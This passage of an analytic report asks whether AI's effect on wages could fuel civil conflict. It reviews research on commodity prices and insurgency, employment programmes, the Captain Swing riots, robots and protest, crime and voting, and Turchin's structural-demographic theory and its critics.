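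The estimated size of the farm effect depends on the purpose of the estimate. In a summary of existing studies that gives the most weight to the most precise ones, a one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices reduces conflict by 0.021 standard deviations. The effect is small per standard deviation, but price changes can be very large. By this estimate, the 190% rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 reduced attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55%.

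A second method, random effects, allows the true effect to differ from place to place and estimates what a new study in a new place would find on average. The farm effect then shrinks to 0.009 and is no longer statistically significant, while the oil effect stays at 0.010 and remains significant. Applying these results to AI means applying them to a new setting, so the second method is more relevant. Its estimates give weaker support to the idea that low wages cause fighting than to the idea that wealth worth seizing does.

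Some of the variation between places fits the theory. Higher banana prices worsened conflict only where large plantations, rather than small farms, grew the fruit. So a crop's effect on conflict can depend on how much of the money goes to workers. But explanations like this are easy to find after the fact. Blair and colleagues also had to assume that whole categories of goods were labour-intensive, because few studies measure how much labour goes into producing them.

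Most of these studies count attacks or deaths in ongoing wars, which doesn't show whether hard times can start a civil war. In *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (2014), Bazzi and Blattman found that export prices had no effect on the outbreak of new conflicts, even when the shock was large and the country was at high risk. Rising prices did seem to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly. In a 2011 version of the study, Bazzi and Blattman had gone further and argued that errors and journals' preference for striking results had probably distorted the whole field. Blair and colleagues later tested for such a preference and found no sign of it.

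Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, reanalyzed Bazzi and Blattman's data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007 and reached a different conclusion by changing one step. To measure how much a change in world prices matters to a country, researchers weight each good's price by its share of the country's exports. Bazzi and Blattman updated these shares every year, using averages from two to four years earlier, while Ciccone kept them fixed.

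The difference matters because exports can change when a country becomes unstable. If farmers abandon their coffee in the years before a war, coffee's weight in the updated index falls, so the index reflects the approaching war as well as world prices. With fixed weights, a one-standard-deviation (roughly 20%) rise in farm prices over three years lowered the risk of a civil war starting by about 30%. In sub-Saharan Africa after 1980, the reduction was about 60%. With the updated weights, the effect was less than half as large and could have been due to chance.

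Ciccone has the better argument about the weights, since world prices are used to keep local events out of the measurement. But the result is fragile. When Ciccone used only each country's main farm export, also with a fixed weight, the effect over the full fifty years was no longer statistically significant. Civil wars start in only about two of every hundred country-years, so a few outbreaks can change the result. A collapse in farm incomes probably makes civil war more likely in poor countries, but how much more likely is not well known.

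It is also uncertain how much of this comes from cheaper recruits and how much from governments that can no longer pay their soldiers. *The Elusive Peace Dividend of Development Policy* (Rohner and Thoenig, 2021), a review of research on conflict and poverty, notes that many researchers had thought the two explanations impossible to tell apart. Rohner and Thoenig think later work on food prices in Africa suggests that the opportunity cost of fighting, the income recruits give up, matters more.

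### Unemployment and insurgency

*Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2009) compared survey data on unemployment with attacks on government and allied forces in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines. Places with more unemployment did not have more attacks, and if anything had fewer. This does not fit the argument that low wages help armed groups to recruit, since unemployment should then help them even more. American commanders and aid agencies in Iraq and Afghanistan assumed that it did, and spent heavily on projects to keep young men busy.

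Berman and colleagues consider several reasons why insurgent violence might be lower where unemployment is higher. Where business is good, insurgents have more to extort and more reason to fight for control. Checkpoints and curfews may suppress attacks while also reducing trade and putting people out of work. And when people are short of money, a government can buy information about insurgents more cheaply. According to Wilson Quarterly (2012), the researchers caution that jobless men may still be drawn to insurgency, but that other factors hide the connection.

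These findings weaken the case for the policy more than they weaken the model. In the model, a local boom raises both wages and the value of what can be stolen, so fighting could rise or fall. The evidence is also weaker than the evidence on prices, because checkpoints can affect local unemployment but not the world price of coffee. Still, all three countries had an insurgency under way, and if insurgents mainly needed idle young men, a link between unemployment and fighting should have appeared in at least one of them.

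One likely reason is that armed groups are small. At the height of Colombia's war, the two main guerrilla forces and the paramilitaries together had roughly 35,000 to 41,000 fighters, or about one person in a thousand. Groups that small can find enough recruits whether unemployment is 5% or 15%. Lower wages would still help a commander with a fixed budget hire more men, but money, weapons and neighbours who keep quiet may be harder to find than volunteers. In the worked example, several per cent of all labour goes into seizing, which is realistic only if most of that seizing is ordinary crime.

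### Paying people to stay at work

Experiments can test the link between work and fighting more directly, by giving some people better work and seeing whether they fight less. Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan did this in Liberia after its civil wars, in a study published in 2016. The men were mostly former fighters who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. A charity offered some of them, chosen at random, counselling, farm training, and tools or other start-up supplies. More than a year after the programme ended, these men were farming more, earning more from it and spending fewer hours on illegal work. They had also shown less interest in fighting as mercenaries when war broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire.

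Because of a supply problem, some of the men never received their second batch of supplies and were told to expect cash later. These men cut back on illegal and mercenary activity the most. This suggests that when people decide whether to fight, they consider what they would lose in the future as well as today's wage. Training without supplies or money seemed to have little effect.

The findings from Liberia conflict less than they seem to with those from the three countries that Berman and colleagues studied. The Liberian programme changed the prospects of particular men who already knew how to fight and had commanders who might call on them. A province's unemployment rate mostly covers people whom no armed group would try to recruit. Cheap help aimed at likely recruits could therefore reduce violence even if general job creation has no visible effect on it.

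India has a much broader programme, a rural employment guarantee that since 2006 has entitled every rural household to up to 100 days of paid public work a year. Before it began, failed monsoons tended to increase violence in districts with a Maoist insurgency. The economist Thiemo Fetzer found that the guarantee greatly weakened this link, apparently because people could turn to public work when their crops failed. The programme could have this effect by supporting incomes in bad years, without raising them permanently.

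Even so, the guarantee may have worked partly in other ways. Gaurav Khanna and Laura Zimmermann found that violence at first rose in districts that received it, mainly because the police attacked insurgents more often. They suggest that villagers who valued the programme became more willing to give the police information. If so, the course of an insurgency depends on how a government treats people as well as on the wages it offers.

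Some aid programmes have increased violence. Rohner and Thoenig describe research finding that American food aid increased civil conflict in countries with a recent history of it, probably because armed groups stole the food. In the Philippines, insurgents attacked a World Bank-funded development programme while it was still being prepared, apparently because they feared it would succeed and cost them support. These failures fit the model, since aid that arrives as a stockpile gives people something to seize without making work pay better.

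Money may not be enough even when it reaches the right people. In another Liberian experiment that Rohner and Thoenig report, researchers offered men involved in crime behavioural therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. The effects of therapy alone and cash alone faded, but men who had the therapy and then the cash committed much less crime and violence for at least a year.

### From coffee prices to AI

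Nearly all of this evidence comes from poor farming countries, which are not the ones most exposed to AI. The countries in the studies that Blair and colleagues reviewed are on average about 40% as rich as the whole world and two-thirds more prone to conflict, and Ciccone's sample has no rich countries at all. Civil wars also tend to recur in the same countries. Rohner and Thoenig cite a finding that two-thirds of outbreaks since 1945 happened in countries with more than one civil conflict.

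In the model, wages matter only relative to total income, so wealth alone does not protect a country. Rich countries are safer because their police and courts make seizing output harder, which lowers *A*(*x*) for any amount of effort. In the worked example, halving the share of output that a given effort can seize cuts the labour spent on seizing by three-quarters. At a labour share of 40%, that labour would fall from 6.3% to 1.6%, below the original 2.8%. Competent law enforcement could therefore more than offset a very large fall in the labour share, as long as the government can pay for it.

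The effect also depends on whose wages fall. The basic model has only one kind of worker, any of whom can become a fighter. But AI so far affects mostly office work, while armed groups in Colombia recruited farmhands. Dal Bó and Dal Bó note that inequality increases conflict only if it hurts the kind of worker that fighting uses most. If AI lowers the pay of lawyers and programmers while builders and farm workers keep theirs, the first years of the AI transition might do little to make fighters cheaper to recruit. This would change if displaced office workers started competing for manual jobs, or if robots began to replace manual workers.

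The purchasing power of wages also matters. *Food fights*, from the International Growth Centre, describes research on African food prices which found that higher world prices reduced large-scale conflict in farming areas and increased it in towns, where people have to buy their food. AI might make medical advice, schooling and many other services cheaper, so that lower wages would go further. But it would help much less with rent and food, on which poor households spend most of their money.

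AI's effects would also last longer than those of a fall in coffee prices. Coffee prices recover, sometimes within a few years, and growers who expect this have a reason to wait that people whose occupation has disappeared don't have. The Liberian men's response to the promise of future money suggests that such expectations could strongly affect whether people take up arms. But a lasting change also gives people time to retrain or move, and governments time to set up something like India's guarantee.

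AI would also leave more wealth to fight over, but rebels might not be able to seize it. They can work a diamond field with shovels, but a data centre is worth little without engineers, electricity, spare parts and customers. The nearest comparison in the studies may be large commercial mines. Blair and colleagues could find only four estimates of how the prices of minerals from such mines affect conflict, and these showed no detectable effect. They suggest that the mines are too difficult for rebels to exploit. It would be easier to take over the government and collect AI companies' profits through taxes. Coups and struggles among powerful people would therefore make more sense than rural insurgency, though Bazzi and Blattman found little sign that richer governments attract more attempts to seize them.

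The model's prediction might not hold for automated weapons. Dal Bó and Dal Bó prove that a boom in the capital-intensive industry increases fighting only if fighting uses more labour, relative to capital, than the economy as a whole. A guerrilla army with rifles easily meets this condition, but a force made up mostly of drones might not. In that case, a fall in wages would do little to make the force cheaper, and a high return on capital would make it more expensive to keep machines in battle rather than put them to profitable use elsewhere.

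However, the condition depends on how labour-intensive fighting is relative to the rest of the economy, where AI would also reduce the role of labour. If offices and factories automate faster than armed groups do, fighting could remain relatively labour-intensive even with many more drones in use. Cheaper weapons would also change how much a small group can seize, whatever happens to wages. If rebels benefit most from these weapons, fighting becomes more attractive even when jobs are plentiful, but if governments benefit most, rebels may have little chance of winning anything even with many unemployed recruits.

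## How workers and voters have responded to machines

A machine that replaces workers usually makes its owner richer, so the history of machines should be a better guide to AI than the history of crop prices. Most of the research covers industrial robots since the 1990s, which have led to strikes, some theft, changes in voting and a good deal of apathy. The clearest case of machines causing large-scale violence is much older and comes from English farms.

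### The Captain Swing riots

In early nineteenth-century England, farm labourers threshed grain by hand through the winter to separate it from its husks, and this work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began to destroy the machines. The unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities by 1832. Farmers received threatening letters in the name of "Captain Swing", an invented leader.

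Historians have blamed England's Swing riots of 1830 on many things besides machines, including a poor harvest, overstretched poor relief, Irish immigration and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. To find out how much the machines mattered, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, located threshing machines by searching 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830. They found 549 advertisements that mentioned a "threshing machine", some for farms that came with one and others from manufacturers listing their customers. They added the machines recorded by Board of Agriculture surveyors, then compared the locations of machines and riots across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes without a recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with one.

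This difference could understate or overstate the machines' effect on riots. Farmers who feared a riot might have avoided buying a machine, or the places that bought machines might have been restless for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument, meaning something that influenced where farmers used machines but had no other effect on riots. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay because the clay holds water. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines, and about half as many riots, as parishes with none.

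Heavy-soil parishes had been no calmer than others before 1830, had similar population densities, and grew about as much cereal overall, so the machines probably caused many of the riots. Some doubt remains because the poor harvest of 1830 may have hurt wheat-growing parishes most, whether or not they had machines.

The size of the effect is less certain. In a simple comparison, each recorded machine is associated with nearly 0.4 extra riots, but the estimate based on soil is about 6.5. That estimate is hard to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Part of the explanation is that the newspapers missed most machines. They had carried advertisements for threshing machines in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked them. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the soil-based estimate would be closer to 0.7 riots per machine.

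Machines caused less unrest where labourers could find other work. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had often kept a cow or a few sheep. These are ordinary correlations, because the soil method is too imprecise when applied to half the parishes. But they suggest that people's reaction to losing work depends heavily on what else they can live on.

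Army units eventually put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The unrest did not become a civil war, probably because the rioters had no army and no plan to take power. They wanted winter work and better pay, which they could pursue by attacking individual barns or threatening individual farmers. The government's soldiers still obeyed it. Caprettini and Voth also note that the riots helped bring about a period of political reform. Parliament extended the right to vote in 1832, though not to farm labourers.

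The threshing machine is more like the most worrying forecasts for AI than like most later technology. Within about twenty years, it took away the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most counties. It raised landowners' profits while reducing the labour share, the combination that increases conflict in Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model. It also created few skilled jobs, because horses, women and boys could operate it. Language models have so far had a much smaller effect on employment, and the workers they affect are not concentrated in the same villages.

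### Strikes in China

Most studies of industrial robots estimate a town's exposure from the number of robots each industry has installed, assuming that a town gets more of an industry's robots if more of its people work in that industry. A town that makes cars counts as highly exposed, for example, because car factories use the most robots. To avoid mistaking a local boom or slump for an effect of robots, researchers predict the number of robots in each industry from the number that the same industry installed in other countries.

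China began to install robots in large numbers after 2010. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, used them to replace more than 400,000 jobs between 2012 and 2016. Giuntella and Wang (2019), in *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?*, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots lowered people's hourly wages by about 7% and their chance of having a job by about three percentage points. The losses fell mainly on men, people over 25 and those with little schooling.

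China's government publishes no figures on strikes, so Giuntella and Wang used a count by China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong organisation that searched Chinese social media daily for reports of them. It recorded 184 strikes and protests in 2011 and 2,664 in 2016. A one-standard-deviation increase in a province's exposure to robots raised the rate of strikes and protests by 0.3 standard deviations, and the rate of disputes over layoffs by 0.6. Giuntella and Wang advise caution because the count is noisy. Provinces where more workers post about strikes online will appear to have more strikes, and these may also be the provinces with the most modern factories.

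If the result is right, workers will protest against the effects of automation even under a government that tolerates little opposition. But disputes over pay or layoffs are aimed at employers, and most end without anyone questioning who should govern. Strikes work only while employers need labour, so workers may stop striking as automation advances, even if they are no happier.

### Theft in the United States

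In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model, falling wages push people into crime as well as rebellion. American evidence supports the link to crime, but the effect is small. In *Robots and Crime*, Liang, Sabia and Dave (2025) studied US counties from the early 1990s to 2010, the period in which robots reduced employment most. They found that a 10% increase in exposure to robots raised arrests for property crime, such as burglary and car theft, by 0.2% to 0.3%, with little sign of any effect on violent crime.

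This is what we would expect if people stole to replace lost income. The effect was largest in the first year or two and then shrank. Liang and colleagues put the total cost of the extra crime at about $322 million, less than 0.01% of the annual cost of crime in the United States. Controlling for police resources made little difference to the result, which matters because arrests can also rise when the police work harder.

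The effect of robots on crime may depend on whether they reduce employment. Liang and colleagues mention two studies of robots and crime in China that used similar data from the same years. One found less crime where there were more robots, apparently because less-educated workers had better job opportunities there. The other found more crime of every kind. Nobody seems to know why the two studies disagree.

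### Votes for the radical right

Most people who are unhappy about their prospects do not strike or steal, but they can vote. In *We Were the Robots* (2019), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig examined 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. Radical-right parties gained about 1.8 percentage points where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, a large effect given their average vote share of 5.7%. Voters in these places also moved towards parties with more nationalist programmes in general.

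Anelli and colleagues then looked at about 100,000 individual voters. A person's current job is a poor guide to how much robots have affected them, since a man who would once have worked in a car factory may now clean a restaurant. They therefore predicted each person's occupation from age, sex, education and region, using employment patterns from the early 1990s. In the version published in 2021, people at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work.

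It is less obvious why these voters did not turn to the left, which offers more redistribution. Left-wing parties gained nothing from automation, and the mainstream left may have lost votes. Anelli and colleagues suggest that promises of compensation had become hard to believe, especially after the financial crisis left governments short of money. Automation had also shrunk the unions that once connected factory workers to left-wing parties. People worried about machines may also blame foreigners. In one experiment that Anelli and colleagues describe, participants proposed laying off more immigrants when a company was automating than when it was merely restructuring.

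People more exposed to robots were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics. These attitudes matter more for legitimacy than votes for radical parties do, because people who cast those votes have not given up on elections. It is a separate question whether such parties make war more likely once in power, as some did between the world wars.

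### Staying at home

Automation also leads people to stop voting. *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) compared the effects of robots and Chinese imports between 2000 and 2016. Both reduced household incomes by similar amounts, but only robots reduced turnout. One more robot per thousand workers lowered turnout in presidential elections by about one percentage point. Nationally, this amounted to about a million fewer voters over eight years. Imports had no effect on turnout in presidential elections and may have raised it slightly in House elections.

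An earlier study found that adding one robot per thousand workers put about six people out of work. Chugunova and colleagues estimate that the same increase made about 13 people lose interest in voting, so the discouragement seems to extend beyond those who lose their jobs.

To find out why robots and imports had different effects, researchers showed 835 Americans a made-up newspaper article about factory layoffs. The layoffs were the same in every version, but each version gave one of three reasons for them.

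| Reason given for the layoffs | Said the layoffs were inevitable | Said the federal government could have prevented them |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 49.5% | 6% |
| Restructuring | 36.8% | 3% |
| Foreign competition | 30.3% | 21% |

Participants thought the layoffs were about equally harmful in all three cases, but their views on whether anyone could have stopped them differed between cases. People have little reason to vote about something no politician can change, which could explain why people in places with many robots stay home on election day. The sample came from an online panel and leaned slightly left, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole country.

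American campaigns seem to make the problem worse. They ran fewer and cheaper television advertisements in places with more robots, which may give people there who don't vote even less reason to start. The advertisements they did run there were more likely to connect jobs with trade.

*Engaged Robots, and Disengaged Workers* (González-Rostani, 2022) used surveys from 23 European countries between 2002 and 2018. It found that people in jobs at high risk of automation were about seven percentage points less likely to feel close to a party, six points less likely to vote and two points less likely to protest. The differences were smaller among people with higher incomes and in countries with strong unions. These are correlations, and people in routine jobs may take less interest in politics for other reasons.

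The findings on turnout are compatible with those on the radical right. If moderate voters stay at home, the radical right's share of the vote rises even if it wins nobody over, as González-Rostani points out. But lower turnout can't be the whole explanation. For that share to rise from 5.7% to 7.5% without the radical right winning anyone over, about a quarter of other parties' voters would have to stop voting, far more than any of these studies found. Automation must have changed some people's minds while causing others to stop voting.

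### When people get angry and when they give up

González-Rostani draws on earlier research showing that people tend to protest when their situation is getting worse, but that lasting disadvantage makes them withdraw. This fits both the Swing riots, which broke out when labourers were losing their winter income, and the decline in voting in places where factory work has been disappearing for decades.

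Chugunova and colleagues also found in their experiment that people need to believe someone could have acted differently. An English labourer in 1830 knew which farmer owned the machine and could see that the next parish managed without one, while an American factory worker who thinks robots are inevitable has nobody in particular to be angry with.

Unions and other job opportunities also affect how workers respond to machines. Unions keep people in politics who might otherwise drop out. Jobs in a nearby town let workers leave instead of becoming angry or apathetic, as when a thresher moves to a better job in Manchester.

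With AI, the pattern so far is that young people don't get hired, which seems more likely to produce apathy than unrest. They have no employer to strike against and no colleagues who lost their jobs on the same day, and many can't be sure that AI is why they weren't hired. Sudden layoffs across an industry would be closer to the conditions of 1830.

Two other things suggest an angry response to AI. AI has well-known companies and executives behind it, some of whom predict mass unemployment themselves, so people can find someone to blame more easily than they could with industrial robots. The office workers most exposed to AI also earn more than factory workers did. If income protects people from political apathy, as it seems to in Europe, these workers will be less likely to withdraw, and some would be capable organisers.

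Apathy is less dangerous than anger in the short run because apathetic people don't riot. Over a longer period it could make conflict more likely, since a government has little reason to compensate people who are losing out but don't complain. Their resentment could then be much greater by the time something sets it off.

### What politicians were proposing by 2026

By 2026, legislators had started to talk about AI and work, but not much. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) used a language model to find and classify speeches on the subject among about 1.5 million given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The model's classifications of speeches as relevant or not matched a person's about 98% of the time. The share of speeches about AI and work rose from roughly 0.2% in 2023 to 0.6% in early 2026.

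Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55% involved investing in AI or encouraging people to adopt it. Regulation and restriction made up 22%, and training 21%. Compensation for people who lose out, including unemployment benefits, shorter working hours and a basic income, made up only 2.3%.

This is a warning sign, because sharing the gains is one of the main ways to keep a fast AI transition peaceful. Italo Colantone, who has studied robots and the radical right, notes that firms using robots tend to be successful, so in principle there is money to redistribute. But parliaments have had little reason to discuss it so far. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people may have clearly lost out to AI yet for parties to compete for their votes. Speeches are also a poor guide to what a government would do in an emergency.

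About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view of AI described it as a threat to work, and the radical left was the only group of parties that mainly wanted to restrict it. The radical right unexpectedly sided with conservatives and liberals, mostly presenting AI as an opportunity and warning against falling behind other countries. It has therefore done little to win over the kind of voter who turned to it after losing out to robots.

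That could change quickly if more people lose their jobs. Nationalist parties might benefit from AI even without such a change, since they gained from industrial robots while campaigning largely on other subjects. Their enthusiasm for AI may matter more for relations between countries, because a party that sees AI as a national contest has little reason to slow down.

Voters were worried about AI and jobs well before the current models appeared. In a 2017 European Commission survey cited by González-Rostani, about 72% of Europeans agreed that robots and AI steal people's jobs, and 44% thought a machine could do at least part of their own. Chueri and Törnberg report that recent research has found some public support for slowing the technology down, and they think the public may be more uneasy about AI than parties' proposals reflect. If AI affects trust as robots did, people who lose out will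 also become less satisfied with democracy. However, robots mostly affected factory workers, and office workers may react differently.

Opponents of AI in the United States have targeted data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders published a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres.

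A data centre, like a threshing machine, is large and fixed in one place, which makes it easier to oppose than software. But its opponents can vote, sue and lobby, while the labourers who broke threshing machines in 1830 could do little of this. Opposition to data centres is therefore weak evidence of coming violence, and may even make violence less likely by giving people a lawful way to object. Some of the opposition also has little to do with jobs, since people living nearby may worry more about noise, water and electricity bills.

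### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas, whom they also accuse of trying to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters (Reuters, *Man charged after Molotov cocktail attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*, 2026). The charges include attempted murder, though nobody was hurt (Bloomberg, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026). At a court appearance in July, a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about the man's mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

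The alleged motive for the attack differed from that of the Captain Swing rioters. Court documents quoted by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) describe writings by the suspect about the danger of AI to humanity and "our impending extinction". Someone who fears extinction may turn to violence even if unemployment is low and AI makes everyone richer. If the documents are right about the motive, the case provides almost no evidence about how people react to losing their jobs.

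There were some signs that others might be involved. The suspect's document asked people to join his movement, according to Local News Matters. Gunfire hit Altman's home a few days after the first attack (Barr, 2026, *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*). In June, police were looking for a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

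Even if the woman did help, two people are not an armed group. An organised campaign needs money, weapons, people willing to hide its members, and enough members to carry on after the police arrest some of them. The guerrillas and paramilitaries in Colombia had all of these, but one man asking for followers does not. A lone attacker can kill someone without threatening the government.

The Swing riots fall somewhere between the two. They had no real leader but grew to thousands of incidents, partly because people copied their neighbours, and parishes closer to the first riot saw more unrest. Copying doesn't require an organisation, so isolated attacks on AI companies could also multiply. But in 1830, people copied their neighbours when many of them had lost the same work at the same time of year. As of late 2026, AI had not caused any large group of workers to lose the same work at once.

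## Unemployed graduates and rivalry among elites

The office workers most exposed to AI could do more for a rebellion than the labourers who broke threshing machines. They can write, argue, raise money and run an organisation, and some have friends in government, business or the army. They can also lose more income and status. A law graduate who ends up working in a warehouse has spent years, and often borrowed heavily, preparing for a legal career.

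In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, Peter Turchin, an ecologist who now models history mathematically, argues that the political effects of displacing a group depend on its social power. Engines reduced the number of horses in the United States from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960, with little effect on society because horses have no such power. American men without degrees had slightly more, and many voted for populists as their wages stagnated from the late 1970s, but they lacked the leaders and organisations to do much else. Turchin expects displaced graduates to supply both, and worries most about lawyers. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law, and the number of American lawyers per thousand people rose from 1.5 in 1970 to 4 in 2010.

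The list of revolutionaries is weak evidence, since politicians of every kind have trained in law, and Turchin's other examples include Lincoln and Gandhi. Studies of places where graduates couldn't find work provide better evidence, but Turchin relies mainly on a general theory of why states break down.

### Three pressures in one index

Structural-demographic theory, which the political scientist Jack Goldstone proposed in 1991 and Turchin later developed, holds that nobody can predict the trigger of a revolution, such as a police killing, but that the pressure behind it builds slowly enough to measure. This pressure has three parts. Ordinary people's living standards fall behind the rest of the economy. The number of people who want elite positions outgrows the number of positions, which Turchin calls elite overproduction. The state falls into debt and loses people's trust. Some of those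 who miss out on elite positions then form a "counter-elite" and turn popular anger against the government.

Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, multiply the three pressures together to get a Political Stress Indicator.

| Pressure | How the index measures it |
|---|---|
| Popular distress | (GDP per person ÷ typical wage) × share of people living in cities × share of people aged 20 to 29 |
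| Rivalry among elites | (GDP per person ÷ average elite income) × elite members per government job |
| State weakness | (national debt ÷ GDP) × share of people who distrust the government |

Multiplying the three pressures makes the index very sensitive to their rising together. If one rises by half, so does the index, but if all three do, the index more than triples. A solvent and trusted government could also keep the index low even when workers are angry and there are more lawyers than jobs for them.

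In their term for elites, Turchin and Korotayev assume that elites share whatever output is left after workers' wages. If *ℓ* is the labour share and *e* is the elite's share of the population, the average elite income is (1 − *ℓ*)/*e* times GDP per person. Rivalry is then proportional to *e*²/(1 − *ℓ*), so doubling the elite's share of the population quadruples rivalry if the labour share stays the same. But a fall in the labour share at first makes elites richer and reduces rivalry. If the labour share falls from 60% to 50%, rivalry drops by a fifth, and it returns to its old level only once the elite has grown by about 12%. In the model the elite does eventually grow, because low wages leave more profit to support ambitious people.

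AI might work differently. If it replaced lawyers and programmers, many of them would lose their incomes at once, even if their numbers had not grown, and the profits would go to the owners of AI. The average elite income could rise while most professionals got poorer, and the index would show less rivalry. The general idea of too many people competing for too few positions applies to AI better than the formula does.

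### The forecast for the 2010s

In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Turchin predicted growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade, although unrest had been falling for years. Turchin and Korotayev later checked the prediction against an international database. They found that after 2010, riots and anti-government demonstrations each became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States, and unrest also rose sharply in Britain, France, Italy and Spain.

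Turchin correctly predicted that unrest would rise, but most of it was peaceful. The United States had about five demonstrations for every riot, and the database counts any protest of at least 100 people. Turchin and Korotayev chose these measures because revolutions and purges hardly ever happen in mature Western democracies, so the forecast's success is little evidence about the risk of civil war.

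It is also unclear whether the three pressures caused the unrest, because a single decade is too short to rule out other explanations. Unrest rose at about the same time in five countries with different debts and labour markets, which suggests a shared cause such as the 2008 financial crisis or social media. Turchin had separately identified a 50-year cycle in American violence, due to peak around 2020, that the index does not include.

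Turchin and Korotayev also point to about twenty historical cases that researchers have studied in detail, from the late Roman Republic to the Russian Revolution. They admit that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, because he had used some of the same data to build the theory, but argue that most of the later tests were not. A bigger problem is that nearly all the cases are crises. These cases can show that the pressures often come before a collapse, but judging how dangerous the pressures are would also require many cases in which they rose and the state survived. Britain during the Chartist protests of the 1830s and 1840s is one of the few such cases on the list.

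Outsiders have done little to fill the gap. In *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) reviewed 127 works from Turchin's field. They found 35 that were mainly about this theory, and only two of those tested it.

### Who counts as elite?

Georgescu (2023), in *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, found a flaw in the American index. Turchin and Korotayev had calculated the number and income of elites from ordinary workers' wages without comparing the results with data on actual elites. Their calculation shows elite incomes peaking around 1987 and then falling steeply, but census data show that the share of income going to the richest fifth of households rose throughout. When Georgescu put census figures into the index, it stayed flat instead of climbing after 2010. The remaining variables, including relative wages, government debt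 and distrust, explained only about 18% of the variation in American demonstrations.

Georgescu also measured the size of the elite by counting households earning more than $150,000, which is a weakness because these people have already succeeded and the theory is about those who haven't. Law graduates are a fairer test of the theory. Their average income fell to 75% of its pre-crisis level in 2011 but had reached 154% by 2019, while law schools enrolled fewer students. Turchin's partial answer is that starting salaries for lawyers fall into two groups, with about half near $60,000 and a quarter near $190,000, so a high average can hide many disappointed people.

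The criticism weakens Turchin's account of the past more than it weakens the worry about AI. Georgescu blames the fall in relative wages mostly on automation rather than on Turchin's oversupply of workers, and accepts that the resulting inequality may have contributed to unrest. If that is right, more automation would add to popular distress whatever happened to elites.

In *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk objects that Turchin keeps changing what "elite" means. If it means graduates, Mounk replies, they are doing well: the median household headed by someone with a bachelor's degree earns $117,600, against $80,610 for all households. If it means senators, professors and famous novelists, there have always been more people who wanted to be one than could. *Circulation of Elites in an Adaptive Network Model*, a 2025 study of struggles for power, notes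 that nobody has good figures on how political power is distributed, which partly excuses the changing definition. But a researcher who can choose a different definition for each period will find a surplus elite in most periods.

Mounk accepts that unemployed graduates can destabilise a country. His example is South Korea in 1960, when law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb and most college graduates could not find work that matched their education. He thinks modern Americans are safe from this because a failed novelist or historian can still become an advertising executive, a charity worker or a university administrator. But these are all desk jobs. If AI took them as well, the United States would look more like South Korea in 1960, and Mounk's objection would be much weaker.

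### Graduates without jobs

The Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010, is the best-known recent case. *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* (Campante and Chor, 2012) points out that eight of the twenty countries where average schooling rose most between 1980 and 2010 belonged to the Arab League, among them Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. Jobs had not kept up with the rise in schooling. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also had large gains in schooling but offered plenty of work, and they saw no mass protests, though their governments also had oil money to spend.

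Campante and Chor explain this with opportunity cost, an idea economists also apply to armed groups. Skills learned at school are useful both at work and in politics. When work pays badly, an educated person gives up less by spending time on protest. Grievance alone would not explain why educated people in particular protest, since people can be angry without protesting.

Surveys from 40 countries fit this explanation. People with at least some secondary education were more willing to demonstrate where schooling had grown quickly, but only if unemployment was also high. Voting, which takes little time, showed no such clear pattern. In a companion paper, *The People Want the Fall of the Regime*, Campante and Chor found that education was more strongly linked to protest among people who earned less than others with similar qualifications.

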